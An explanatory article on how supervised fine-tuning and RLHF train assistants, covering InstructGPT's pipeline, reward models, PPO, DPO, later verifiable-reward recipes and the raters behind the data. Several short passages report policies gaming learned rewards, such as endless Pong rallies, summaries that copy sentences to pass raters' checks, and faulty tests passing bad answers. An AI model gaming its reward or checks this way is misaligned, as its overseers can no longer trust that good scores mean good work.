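# Supervised fine-tuning followed by RLHF, and why it trains single replies rather than conversations

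## What problem was this training method built to solve?

Supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to turn a language model that predicts text into an assistant that answers requests. First, the model learns to imitate example replies written by people. Then people compare replies the model generates, and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. OpenAI trained InstructGPT and the first ChatGPT this way in 2022, and later models trained with RLHF include Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude.

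### Predicting text and following instructions

In pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, a program adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) so that it gets better at predicting each next token in an enormous body of text, mostly web pages and books. A token is a word or a piece of one. Given any text, the pretrained model assigns a probability to every possible next token. To generate text, software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The text a person enters is the prompt, and the text the model adds is its output, also called a reply when the model is an assistant. A user's message and the reply to it make up one turn.

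Training a model to predict the next word does not teach it to treat a prompt as a request. Jan Leike, who headed alignment research at OpenAI, liked to illustrate the problem with GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that the company was then selling access to. Kahn's *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”* (2022) retells his example. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might well respond with similar requests, such as to explain climate change or the big bang to a six-year-old. This is a reasonable prediction, because the prompt could easily come from a list of classroom exercises, where the next line would be another exercise. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) quotes Leike calling next-word prediction "very different" from safely and effectively doing the task a user wants done.

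*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the InstructGPT paper, calls the pretraining objective "misaligned" with the objective that users care about. Besides missing instructions, a model that predicts web text well will reproduce some of the errors and abuse that are plentiful in that text.

GPT-3 could already do the tasks if the request was written as a document whose natural continuation was the answer. For instance, a user could write out a few questions with their answers and then add a new question. Doing this well took skill. To give GPT-3 a fair chance in their comparisons, two members of the InstructGPT team competed to find the best text to put in front of a user's request, spending an hour each. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) says the new training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already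 had, because it used less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining. On this view, pretraining had supplied most of the competence, and the new training had to make a helpful answer the probable continuation of a request.

The obvious remedy is fine-tuning, which means training a pretrained model further on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people write example replies, called demonstrations, and the model is trained to predict their words. This helps a good deal, but the model is still only learning to predict text. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes three problems with this. The training objective doesn't distinguish serious errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as choosing the wrong synonym. It also trains the model to imitate poor demonstrations along with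 good ones. And when the model writes by itself, it has to continue from its own words, which may not resemble the human text it trained on, so quality can decline as it writes.

### From backflips to instructions

The second stage, RLHF, grew out of work on robots and video games. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces its intellectual roots further back, to economics, philosophy and optimal control. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to collect more of it. The rule it uses to pick actions is called its policy. When the program is a language model, the policy is the model itself, which gives each possible reply a probability.

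Unlike video games, most things people want done don't come with a score that can serve as the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot learning to scramble an egg. It is hard to write a formula, based on the robot's sensor readings, that gives a high value when the egg is properly scrambled and a low value otherwise. With a rough formula, the robot may satisfy the formula but ruin the egg. Demonstrations don't solve the problem if the robot has many joints and a body unlike ours. A person could still recognise good performance on sight, but these systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and having a person score all of it would be too expensive.

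The researchers trained a second model on a modest number of human judgments and used its output as the reward. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and said which they preferred, usually within five seconds. The researchers asked for comparisons because people gave more consistent comparisons than scores. The contractors judged less than 1% of what the program did. On simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons brought the policy close to the performance it reached with the true reward. Results on Atari games were less consistent, and with human feedback the policy for Q*bert never got past the first level. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips, a behaviour for which no reward formula existed, from 900 comparisons collected in under an hour.

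The study's abstract mentions non-expert preferences, and contractors did supply them for most of the standard tasks, but the researchers themselves judged the clips for the backflip and the other new behaviours. The timing of the comparisons also mattered. When the researchers gathered all of them at the start of training, the policy for Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which produced rallies that went on indefinitely. The learned reward had captured only part of what the game rewards, and the policy exploited the gap. To fix this, the researchers gathered new comparisons as the policy changed.

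Some of the same researchers then moved to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. Raters, meaning people who compare or rank a model's outputs, saw the opening of a passage and picked the best of four continuations. One experiment aimed for cheerful text and another for vivid physical description. 5,000 comparisons were enough for these styles, and people preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 86% of the time. Summarisation went less well, even with 60,000 comparisons. The trained models became "smart copiers", which lifted whole sentences from the source and skipped the preamble. Raters liked these summaries better than ones written by people, but no better than the first three sentences of the text. The researchers suspected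 that some raters were using copying as a quick check of accuracy, in which case the model had learned to produce text that passed this check.

Stiennon and colleagues returned to summarisation the following year with larger models and much closer supervision of the raters. They trained the raters, answered their questions in a shared chat room and checked their judgments against the researchers' own. The models summarised posts from the discussion site Reddit, each of which came with a summary by its author. Training on human feedback clearly beat imitation. Raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback to the Reddit authors' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only imitated such summaries. The feedback models wrote longer summaries, which accounted for some of the gain, but correcting for length reduced the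 preference by only about five points.

The structure of the task changed in the move from robots to text. Each movement a simulated robot makes changes the position from which it makes the next, and the 2017 reward model scored stretches of such behaviour. In summarisation, the model takes one post and writes one summary, which receives a score as a whole, and the task ends there. That is a natural setup for summarising Reddit posts.

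InstructGPT kept the arrangement and widened the task to nearly anything OpenAI's customers typed. In its pipeline, contractors write demonstrations, and SFT trains GPT-3 to imitate them. The resulting model generates several replies to each prompt in a larger set, and contractors rank them from best to worst. A separate model, the reward model, learns from these rankings to give any prompt and reply a single score. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes a reply to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes the policy more likely to write replies that score well, with a penalty for drifting far from the SFT model. Because people take no part in this last step, a limited number of rankings can guide a lot of training. Raters preferred the replies of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred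 times larger.

ChatGPT followed on 30 November 2022. OpenAI (2022) said it used the same training methods as InstructGPT, but collected the data slightly differently. Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. To collect rankings, OpenAI took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the model's messages at random, generated several alternatives, and had the trainers rank them.

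### One request or several rounds

Suppose the manager of an apartment building asks an assistant for a notice telling tenants that the water will be off on Tuesday from nine to noon. The assistant writes a full, polite page, much of it apology. The manager replies, "Far shorter, and don't apologise, the city is doing this." The assistant cuts the notice to two sentences and names the city, but leaves out the hours. The manager writes, "Good, now put the times back," and prints the third version, which is right.

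The manager's exchange was a corrective interaction, in which the user says what is wrong with a reply and the model tries again, here twice. If the manager had trimmed the first page by hand, it would have been a single-turn request. A rater who sees only the opening request and the first reply may well give that reply high marks, because it is polite and complete. OpenAI reported that its trainers preferred longer answers that look more comprehensive. The reply's drawback shows up only in the two further messages the manager had to write.

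Single-turn training rewards each reply separately and treats anything said earlier as fixed input. The second reply above would gain for its brevity and lose for the missing hours, and nothing the manager wrote afterwards would affect the first reply's score. In multi-turn training, a reply also gets credit or blame for what happens later in the conversation. The first reply could then lose marks for the rounds of correction it caused, and a reply that began by asking how long the notice should be could gain marks for the rounds it saved. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it listed among the model's limitations that it usually guessed what a user meant by an ambiguous request, when ideally it would have asked. OpenAI did not say that rewarding replies one at a time was the cause.

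In *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control*, a study of teaching robots by chat, Liang, Xia and colleagues (2024) write that a common approach is to fine-tune a model on expert inputs and outputs, then apply RLHF using rankings from non-experts. Such work, they say, often concentrates on "mapping from single user inputs to preferred outputs". They make this criticism in their review of earlier literature to explain why they wanted a different method, and they offer no measurements to support it. As a claim about how assistants learn, it needs testing, as does the suggestion that a model trained this way will be worse at taking correction.

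Both halves of the description are simplifications. For InstructGPT, the experts and the non-experts were the same people. One team of about 40 contractors wrote the demonstrations and ranked the outputs, and Ouyang and colleagues chose them for their sensitivity to harmful content and to the preferences of different groups, not for knowing the subject of every prompt. "Single-turn" is also ambiguous, because it can describe either the text a model trains on or the unit that earns the reward. About 8% of the prompts in InstructGPT's ranking data were chat, and ChatGPT's trainers wrote entire conversations, but they ranked alternatives for only one message at a time.

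## How do demonstrations and rankings become a trained model?

Every stage of InstructGPT's training uses a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$. In a chat, $x$ holds the whole conversation so far and $y$ is only the next message. The policy $\pi$ gives each possible reply a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$.

### Imitating demonstrations

A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. SFT adjusts the model's parameters, written $\theta$, to make this product large for the demonstrations. Products of many small numbers are awkward to compute with, so the training program minimises the negative logarithm of the product, which is a sum:

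$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the demonstration's token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before it, and $T$ is the number of tokens. All logarithms are natural. This quantity is a loss, which means a quantity that training is designed to make small. Suppose the model gives the three tokens of a demonstration probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. The whole demonstration then has a probability of 0.04, and the loss is 0.69 + 0.22 + 2.30, or about 3.2, most of which comes from the token with a probability of 0.1.

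Pretraining uses a loss of the same form, so SFT changes the text much more than the task. One difference is that in SFT the loss usually covers only the assistant's tokens. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon recipe for turning a public pretrained model into an assistant, applied the loss to 27.0 billion of its 44.5 billion tokens, leaving out standing instructions, users' messages and tool output.

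In the formula, $y_{<t}$ always contains the demonstrator's words, so the loss does not measure the decline in quality that may occur when the model continues from its own words.

SFT for InstructGPT used 12,725 training prompts, of which contractors wrote 11,295 and customers supplied 1,430. There were fewer separate tasks than prompts, because Ouyang and colleagues often built several prompts from one instruction by attaching different sets of worked examples. Most demonstrations were short, with a median length of 18 tokens on contractors' prompts and 39 on customers' prompts.

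The team trained the model on this data for 16 passes. After the first pass, its loss on demonstrations kept aside for testing began to rise, which normally means that a model is memorising its training examples. But further passes improved both its reward-model scores and people's ratings of its replies, so the team chose the final SFT model by reward-model score rather than by this loss.

### From rankings to scores

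To make a reward model, the researchers took a language model and replaced its last layer, which produces probabilities for the next token, with one that produces a single number, $r(x, y)$. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of every size, because training a 175-billion-parameter one was sometimes unstable and using it would have taken much more compute.

Raters supply an order, not numbers, so the researchers needed an assumption about how scores relate to choices. They used the Bradley–Terry model, named after R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry, who published it in 1952 for experiments based on paired comparisons. In this model, the probability that a rater prefers reply $y_1$ to reply $y_2$ is

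$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The difference between the two scores is therefore the log odds of preference, meaning the logarithm of the chance that the rater picks $y_1$ divided by the chance that the rater picks $y_2$. Equal scores imply even odds. For a pair in which the rater preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the loss is $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, which is small when the reward model gives a high probability to the choice the rater made.

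Suppose the reward model gives a short version of the apartment manager's notice 1.2 and a long version 0.4. The difference of 0.8 implies a 69% chance that a rater prefers the short notice. If the rater does, the loss is $-\log 0.69$, or about 0.37. If the rater prefers the long one, the loss is about 1.17, and training changes the scores more. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same probabilities and losses, because both depend only on the difference. The scale therefore has no natural zero, so before reinforcement learning the team shifted the scores to make the contractors' demonstrations average 0.

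The Bradley–Terry model puts all replies to a prompt on a single scale. If A scores 0.8 above B and B scores 0.5 above C, then A must score 1.3 above C, which implies a 79% chance that a rater prefers A to C. The model can't represent two groups of raters with opposite tastes. If half of them always choose the short notice and half always choose the long one, the best fit gives both notices the same score, as it would if every rater tossed a coin.

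InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine replies to each prompt, which takes less work than judging every pair separately. A ranking of $K$ replies settles every pair among them. Each reply pairs with $K-1$ others, and this counts each pair twice, so there are $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons: 6 for four replies and 36 for nine. The 33,207 training prompts could therefore give anywhere from about 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons, less the ties, which the researchers dropped. With $\binom{K}{2}$ as the usual shorthand for $K(K-1)/2$, the full loss is

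$$L_{\text{RM}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the data.

At first the researchers shuffled all the comparisons together and treated each one as a separate example. If a prompt had nine replies, each reply could be used in eight separate updates to the reward model in one pass through the data. The 36 comparisons also overlapped heavily, since they all came from one person's ranking of the same nine replies. The reward model overfitted to those replies and did worse on new ones.

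The solution was to keep all of a prompt's comparisons together as one element of a batch, the group of examples processed before each update to the parameters. Each reply then affects only one update per pass through the data. This also took less computation, because the reward model processes each of the nine replies once and its nine scores are reused for all 36 comparisons. Accuracy on new comparisons improved a lot. In a later test, reward models predicted the choices of raters whose rankings were not in the training data 69.6% of the time, while the raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

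### Training against the scores

The last stage used 31,144 prompts, all from customers, in rounds of 512. The whole run took 256,000 replies, about eight for each prompt. The policy's parameters, now written $\phi$, changed so as to increase

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\phi}\left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} \right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{pretraining}}\big[\log \pi_\phi(x)\big]$$

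The term $r(x,y)$ is the reply's score. The term with $\beta$ is the KL penalty, which compares the reply's probability under the current policy with its probability under the SFT model. The logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second, averaged over the policy's own replies, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as the policy favours replies that the SFT model would rarely write. The penalty discourages such replies because the reward model learned mostly from replies written by SFT models, so its scores are less trustworthy for very different text. The penalty also helps stop the policy from giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

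Ouyang and colleagues got poor human ratings when the penalty's strength, $\beta$, was 0 or 2. The best values were around 0.01 and 0.02, and they used 0.02. The last term, weighted by $\gamma$ = 27.8, mixes in ordinary next-token training on pretraining text. They added it to reverse drops in performance on public benchmarks.

A program can't improve this objective by simply following its slope, as it does in SFT, because the replies come from a series of discrete random choices. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that estimates which choices turned out well. A second network, the value model, starts as a copy of the reward model and learns to predict the eventual reward from the text so far. If a reply does better than predicted after a token, that token has a positive advantage, $A_t$. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more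 probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

One lucky reply could still push the policy too far, so PPO limits the benefit from any single update. It compares the token's new probability with its probability when the policy wrote the reply, and calls the ratio $\rho_t$. For each token, it then maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

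where "clip" cuts off the ratio at the two limits, and $\epsilon$ was 0.2 for InstructGPT. If a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.10, raising it to 0.12 helps the objective, but raising it further in the same update adds nothing. Clipping limits the size of each step, while the KL penalty limits the total distance from the SFT model.

### What the best policy looks like

Leaving out the pretraining term, it is possible to work out exactly which policy the objective favours. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the derivation, which builds on earlier work. Fix one prompt and write $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the SFT model, which serves as the reference. The aim is to choose the probabilities $\pi(y)$ that maximise

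$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[ r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \right]$$

Now take each reply's probability under the SFT model, multiply it by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, and divide by the total, $Z$, so that the results add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of these new probabilities:

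$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

Put this expression into the objective in place of $r(y)$. The reference probabilities cancel, which leaves

$$\beta \log Z - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

The policy has no effect on $\beta \log Z$. The sum is the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are the same. The objective is therefore largest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

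Suppose there are only three possible replies. The SFT model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and $\beta$ is 1. Multiplying the probabilities by $e^0$, $e^1$ and $e^2$ gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, which add up to about 2.15. Dividing by this total gives an optimal policy of about 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34.

The third reply has the highest reward, but the second is slightly more likely because the SFT model rarely produced the third. Always giving the third reply would give a reward of 2 and a penalty of $\log(1/0.1)$, or 2.30, so the total would be −0.30. Leaving the SFT model unchanged would give an average reward of 0.5 and no penalty. The optimal policy has a total of 0.77. With a weaker penalty, $\beta = 0.5$, the optimal probabilities become about 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66.

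On this account, reinforcement learning redistributes probability among replies that the SFT model could already write, and a reply that it would almost never write stays rare unless its reward is very high. InstructGPT's penalty was weak compared with the one in the example. With $\beta$ at 0.02, a one-point advantage in reward multiplies a reply's relative probability by $e^{50}$, so the optimum would put nearly all the probability on the highest-scoring replies. A run of 256,000 sampled replies is too short to reach that optimum. The formula therefore gives the direction of training, and stopping early helps keep the policy close to the SFT model.

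### Dropping the separate reward model

Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same formula in reverse. Given a policy, the formula determines the reward for which that policy would be optimal, apart from the constant $\beta \log Z$. In the example, the logarithms of the ratios of optimal to original probabilities are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23, which rise in steps of 1, as the rewards do.

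The missing constant would be a problem if anyone had to compute it, because $Z$ is a sum over every possible reply. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $\beta \log Z$ is the same in both, so it cancels. What remains of the reward is $s_\theta(y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, which compares a reply's probability under the policy with its probability under the reference. Putting this into the reward model's loss gives

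$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[ \log \sigma\big( s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l) \big) \Big]$$

This loss uses only the policy, the fixed reference model and the comparisons, so training needs no separate reward model or value model, and the policy generates no text during training. At the start, the policy and the reference are identical, so the implied chance of each preference is 50% and the loss is 0.69. Training then raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, with the largest changes for pairs that the policy currently puts in the wrong order. Without this weighting, raising the probability of preferred replies and lowering that of rejected ones could make the model produce degenerate text. Because DPO's loss depends only on the relative probability, it can fall even while the preferred reply becomes less probable, as long as the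 rejected reply's probability falls faster.

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. On Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's did so about 57% of the time, each at its best setting. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of direct comparisons. The evidence for dialogue was weaker because they tested only single exchanges and could not get a publicly available PPO-trained model to do better than its base model. They used the best of 128 sampled replies as a rough stand-in for PPO.

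PPO and DPO have the same ideal solution, but they can produce different models when data is limited. PPO gets scores for new replies as the policy changes. DPO in its basic form learns from a fixed set of comparisons, which may not include the kinds of reply the policy later writes. Lambert writes that methods based on reinforcement learning "continue to win out" over simpler alternatives, though he adds that the advantage is hard to quantify.

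### What the training did for InstructGPT

Raters preferred the small InstructGPT to a GPT-3 more than a hundred times larger. The team also trained an InstructGPT at GPT-3's full size of 175 billion parameters. Raters preferred its replies to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given carefully chosen examples before the request. The prompts came from customers whose data was not used in training.

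Raters preferred InstructGPT's replies to those of the SFT model of the same size about 73% of the time, which is the best comparison for judging how much the rankings added to the demonstrations. The choice of tasks also mattered. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on two large public collections of language tasks with instructions, and raters preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models 78% and 79% of the time. Those collections contain many tasks with short, easily marked answers, such as classification, while more than half of customers' requests asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming.

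On tasks that called for answers based only on the supplied text, InstructGPT invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When told to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but it showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias. SFT used 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computation and the final stage used 60, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's pretraining.

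The first version of reinforcement learning, without the pretraining term, made the model worse at several standard tests. The figures below are for 175-billion-parameter models, with a few worked examples in each prompt. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension, HellaSwag tests common sense by having the model choose the most plausible continuation, and the last test measures translation from French to English. Higher scores are better in every row.

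| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO alone | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Mixing pretraining text into RLHF brought SQuADv2 scores back to GPT-3's level and HellaSwag scores above it. DROP and translation scores stayed somewhat below GPT-3's, and raters liked the replies about as much as before. Scores recovered less when the prompt had no worked examples. On DROP without examples, GPT-3 scored 27.5, the SFT model 15.8 and the RLHF model trained with pretraining text 15.2, so most of the loss had already appeared after supervised fine-tuning.

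The team also tried a stronger KL penalty, which keeps the model closer to an earlier version. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, they raised the penalty to 100 times its normal strength and used the original GPT-3 as the reference. The reward fell sharply, and the scores still did not fully recover. One likely reason they did not is that the penalty measures change only on replies to customers' prompts, whereas training on pretraining text acts directly on the model's predictions for other kinds of writing.

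### Rewards from automatic checks

Recipes published in 2025 and 2026 still use imitation followed by reinforcement learning, but with more stages and different sources of reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, gives the usual order as pretraining, SFT, preference tuning and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a program checks whether a reply is correct, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running code on a set of tests.

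*DéjàQ* (2026), a paper on generating new training problems, writes the objective as the average reward minus a KL penalty, as in RLHF without the pretraining term. The reward is 1 for a correct reply and 0 for an incorrect one. The formula for the best policy still applies, so every correct reply's probability grows by the same factor relative to the incorrect ones. People don't have to rank replies, and there is no learned score for the policy to exploit, although a faulty test can still pass a bad answer.

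Tülu 3 (2024) was an early open recipe of this kind. Lambert describes it as using about a million SFT examples, mostly written by other models, then about a million preference pairs, and then RLVR on roughly 10,000 prompts. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a study of whether one can tell which texts a model trained on, used the same sequence of SFT, DPO and RLVR. It kept PPO for its 7- and 13-billion-parameter models and initialized the value model from a reward model, so a network fitted to preferences still helped to train on checked answers.

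*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models with openly published data and code. Its reasoning models were trained in the same sequence, but their DPO stage used no human rankings. For each prompt, a strong model wrote the preferred reply and a much weaker one wrote the rejected reply, on the assumption that the strong model's reasoning would usually be better. The final stage used about 105,000 prompts, roughly four-fifths of them in mathematics, coding or precise instruction-following, where a program could check the replies. For instruction-following, the program tested whether the reply met every stated constraint. Replies in general chat can't be checked this way, so another language model scored each one from 0 to 1, sometimes comparing it with a reference answer.

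Olmo 3 also replaced PPO with a version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which doesn't need a value model. The policy writes several replies to the same prompt, and GRPO compares each reply's reward with the group's average. If two of eight replies are correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct replies get an advantage of 0.75 and the others get −0.25. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt, so Ettinger and colleagues filtered out such groups. They also dropped the KL penalty, and report that this did not make training unstable or lead the policy to over-optimise the reward. Their rewards came mainly from checks, so this is weak evidence that dropping the penalty would be safe with a learned reward model.

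In *Rufus-Air*, Chang and colleagues ordered the training stages largely by how easily a policy could exploit the reward. SFT on 9 million examples from public datasets came first, followed by reinforcement learning on reasoning and coding, where programs check the answers. Instruction-following and several stages of training with tools came next. RLHF, which trained open-ended qualities that no program can check, came last because its reward was the easiest to exploit. The coding stage raised the score on a programming test from 68.6 to 75.9. The RLHF stage raised the win rate on a creative writing test from 38.6% to 53.0%, still below the 60.3% achieved by the pretrained model developer's own assistant. No stage used new human annotation, so the name RLHF now covers training that may be only indirectly connected to the people who originally supplied the feedback.

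According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), for tasks whose answers were hard to check, the Chinese company DeepSeek dropped the reward model that gives a single score. The model being trained learned to judge replies as well as write them, using written criteria and reasoning before each judgment. This needed only a small set of human annotations. DeepSeek still fine-tuned specialist models for different fields and then trained them with GRPO, using rules or tests where answers were easy to check.

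DeepSeek then combined more than ten specialists into one model by on-policy distillation. The combined model writes its own replies, and training moves its token probabilities at each point toward the relevant specialist's. This training also uses a KL divergence, but here it measures the distance to the specialists that the model should come to resemble. Lambert reports that several other developers have adopted the technique, though adoption is far from universal.

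Even the order of the stages now varies. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of six open models. Three had SFT after reinforcement learning, two had SFT but no reinforcement learning, and the smallest had no SFT. Other models, mainly DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, generated the demonstrations. For the main part of the training, the developers used all of these demonstrations without first checking that the answers were correct.

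## Who writes the demonstrations, and who ranks the answers?

For InstructGPT, one team of contractors both wrote the demonstrations and ranked the answers, so the description "expert demonstrations, non-expert rankings" doesn't fit. The same team also did the main evaluations, so the people judging the model were largely those whose preferences it had learned. As a check, the researchers hired a second group who had supplied no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate.

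OpenAI found the contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data company. Ouyang and colleagues had candidates flag sensitive text, rank replies, write answers to delicate requests, and name the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to judge sensitive text. They looked for roughly 75% agreement with the researchers on flagging and ranking, and an average of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. The screening did not test knowledge of medicine, law or programming. Of the 19 contractors who answered a voluntary survey, about nine in ten had a degree and none had a doctorate. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, followed by American. Contractors were generally supposed to skip items that needed expertise they lacked, so difficult technical requests were probably less likely to be ranked.

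Anthropic's first large project of this kind used no human demonstrations. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes training a model to behave as if it had just read some example conversations, then moving directly to training on human preferences. Most of the raters were US workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and the rest came from Upwork. The researchers spot-checked the workers' side of the conversations and did not select workers by how well their choices agreed with anyone else's. They expected people who wrote well and kept a discussion interesting to be good judges of replies too. They mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" meant.

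According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's account of its open chat models, annotators hired through outside vendors wrote 27,540 demonstrations, and annotators also made more than 1.4 million comparisons. Meta tested applicants on grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose about their training, notes that these tests were for writing demonstrations and may not have applied to the annotators who compared answers. It found no information on how many annotators there were or who they were.

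The three projects also differed in who wrote the requests. InstructGPT's contractors mostly ranked replies to customers' requests, so they had to infer what each customer wanted without seeing where the reply would be used. They marked 7.9% of the prompts in the ranking data as ambiguous. A contractor comparing drafts of the apartment manager's notice could not have known that the manager wanted two sentences. Anthropic's and Meta's raters wrote their own prompts, so they knew what they had asked for. However, a request made up for a paid task may not resemble one from someone who needs the answer.

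### Is judging easier than writing?

Many of Meta's researchers began by favouring demonstrations, because a complete written reply gives the model more to learn from than a choice between two replies. They changed their minds, according to *Llama 2*, because even capable annotators write unevenly and SFT copies their poor demonstrations too. The skill of the best writers also limits what the model can learn by imitation. A rater, however, can reject a bad reply without being able to write a better one. If the model produces a better reply than any annotator would have written, a rater can recognise it and training can make similar replies more likely.

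Comparisons also take less work, since reading two replies and picking one is usually easier than composing a good answer. Meta collected about fifty comparisons for every demonstration. It shifted its budget toward comparisons after its researchers checked 180 demonstrations by hand against replies from the SFT model and found that the model's replies were often just as good. This suggests that more demonstrations from the same vendors would have improved the model little, though the check was small and done by the model's own developers.

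In a more direct test, Anthropic hired professional writers to compose nearly ideal conversations between a person and an assistant, then had crowdworkers compare the writers' final replies with the model's. The crowdworkers preferred the model's replies 56% of the time. To avoid picking a flattering example, Bai and colleagues generated 17 replies to each prompt and used the one their reward model ranked in the middle. They still urge caution, because many of the writers' prompts were "softball questions" that a model could easily answer well. The crowdworkers also came from the pool of people whose preferences had trained the model. This narrow win is therefore better evidence that the model had learned its raters' preferences than that it could replace a good writer.

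No one in these projects measured whether people are more consistent when they compare answers than when they write them. *Llama 2* says only that this is "arguably" so. The painting analogy works best for tone, clarity and length, where the reader's reaction is much of what matters. It is weaker for a question about drug doses, because a wrong answer can look as good as a right one to a rater who doesn't know the subject. If the rater prefers the wrong answer, the error is passed on to the model.

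Rankings from non-experts don't necessarily damage expert skills. Anthropic's crowdworkers probably knew little about programming, and their conversations contained hardly any code. When Anthropic used their preferences to train models that already specialised in Python, the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, did modestly better on a programming test afterwards, while small models did worse. Giving the original large model a few suitable examples in its prompt worked slightly better than this training, so the training probably made the model's existing ability easier to use without adding to it.

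### What the agreement figures mean

Researchers often measure the quality of rankings by how often two people choose the same reply from a pair. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so 73% is a little under halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

| Who agreed with whom | Agreement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT's training raters with one another | 72.6% | Ouyang and colleagues |
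| InstructGPT's held-out raters with one another | 77.3% | Ouyang and colleagues |
| Researchers with one another, on summaries | 73% | Stiennon and colleagues |
| Raters with researchers, on summaries | 77% | Stiennon and colleagues |
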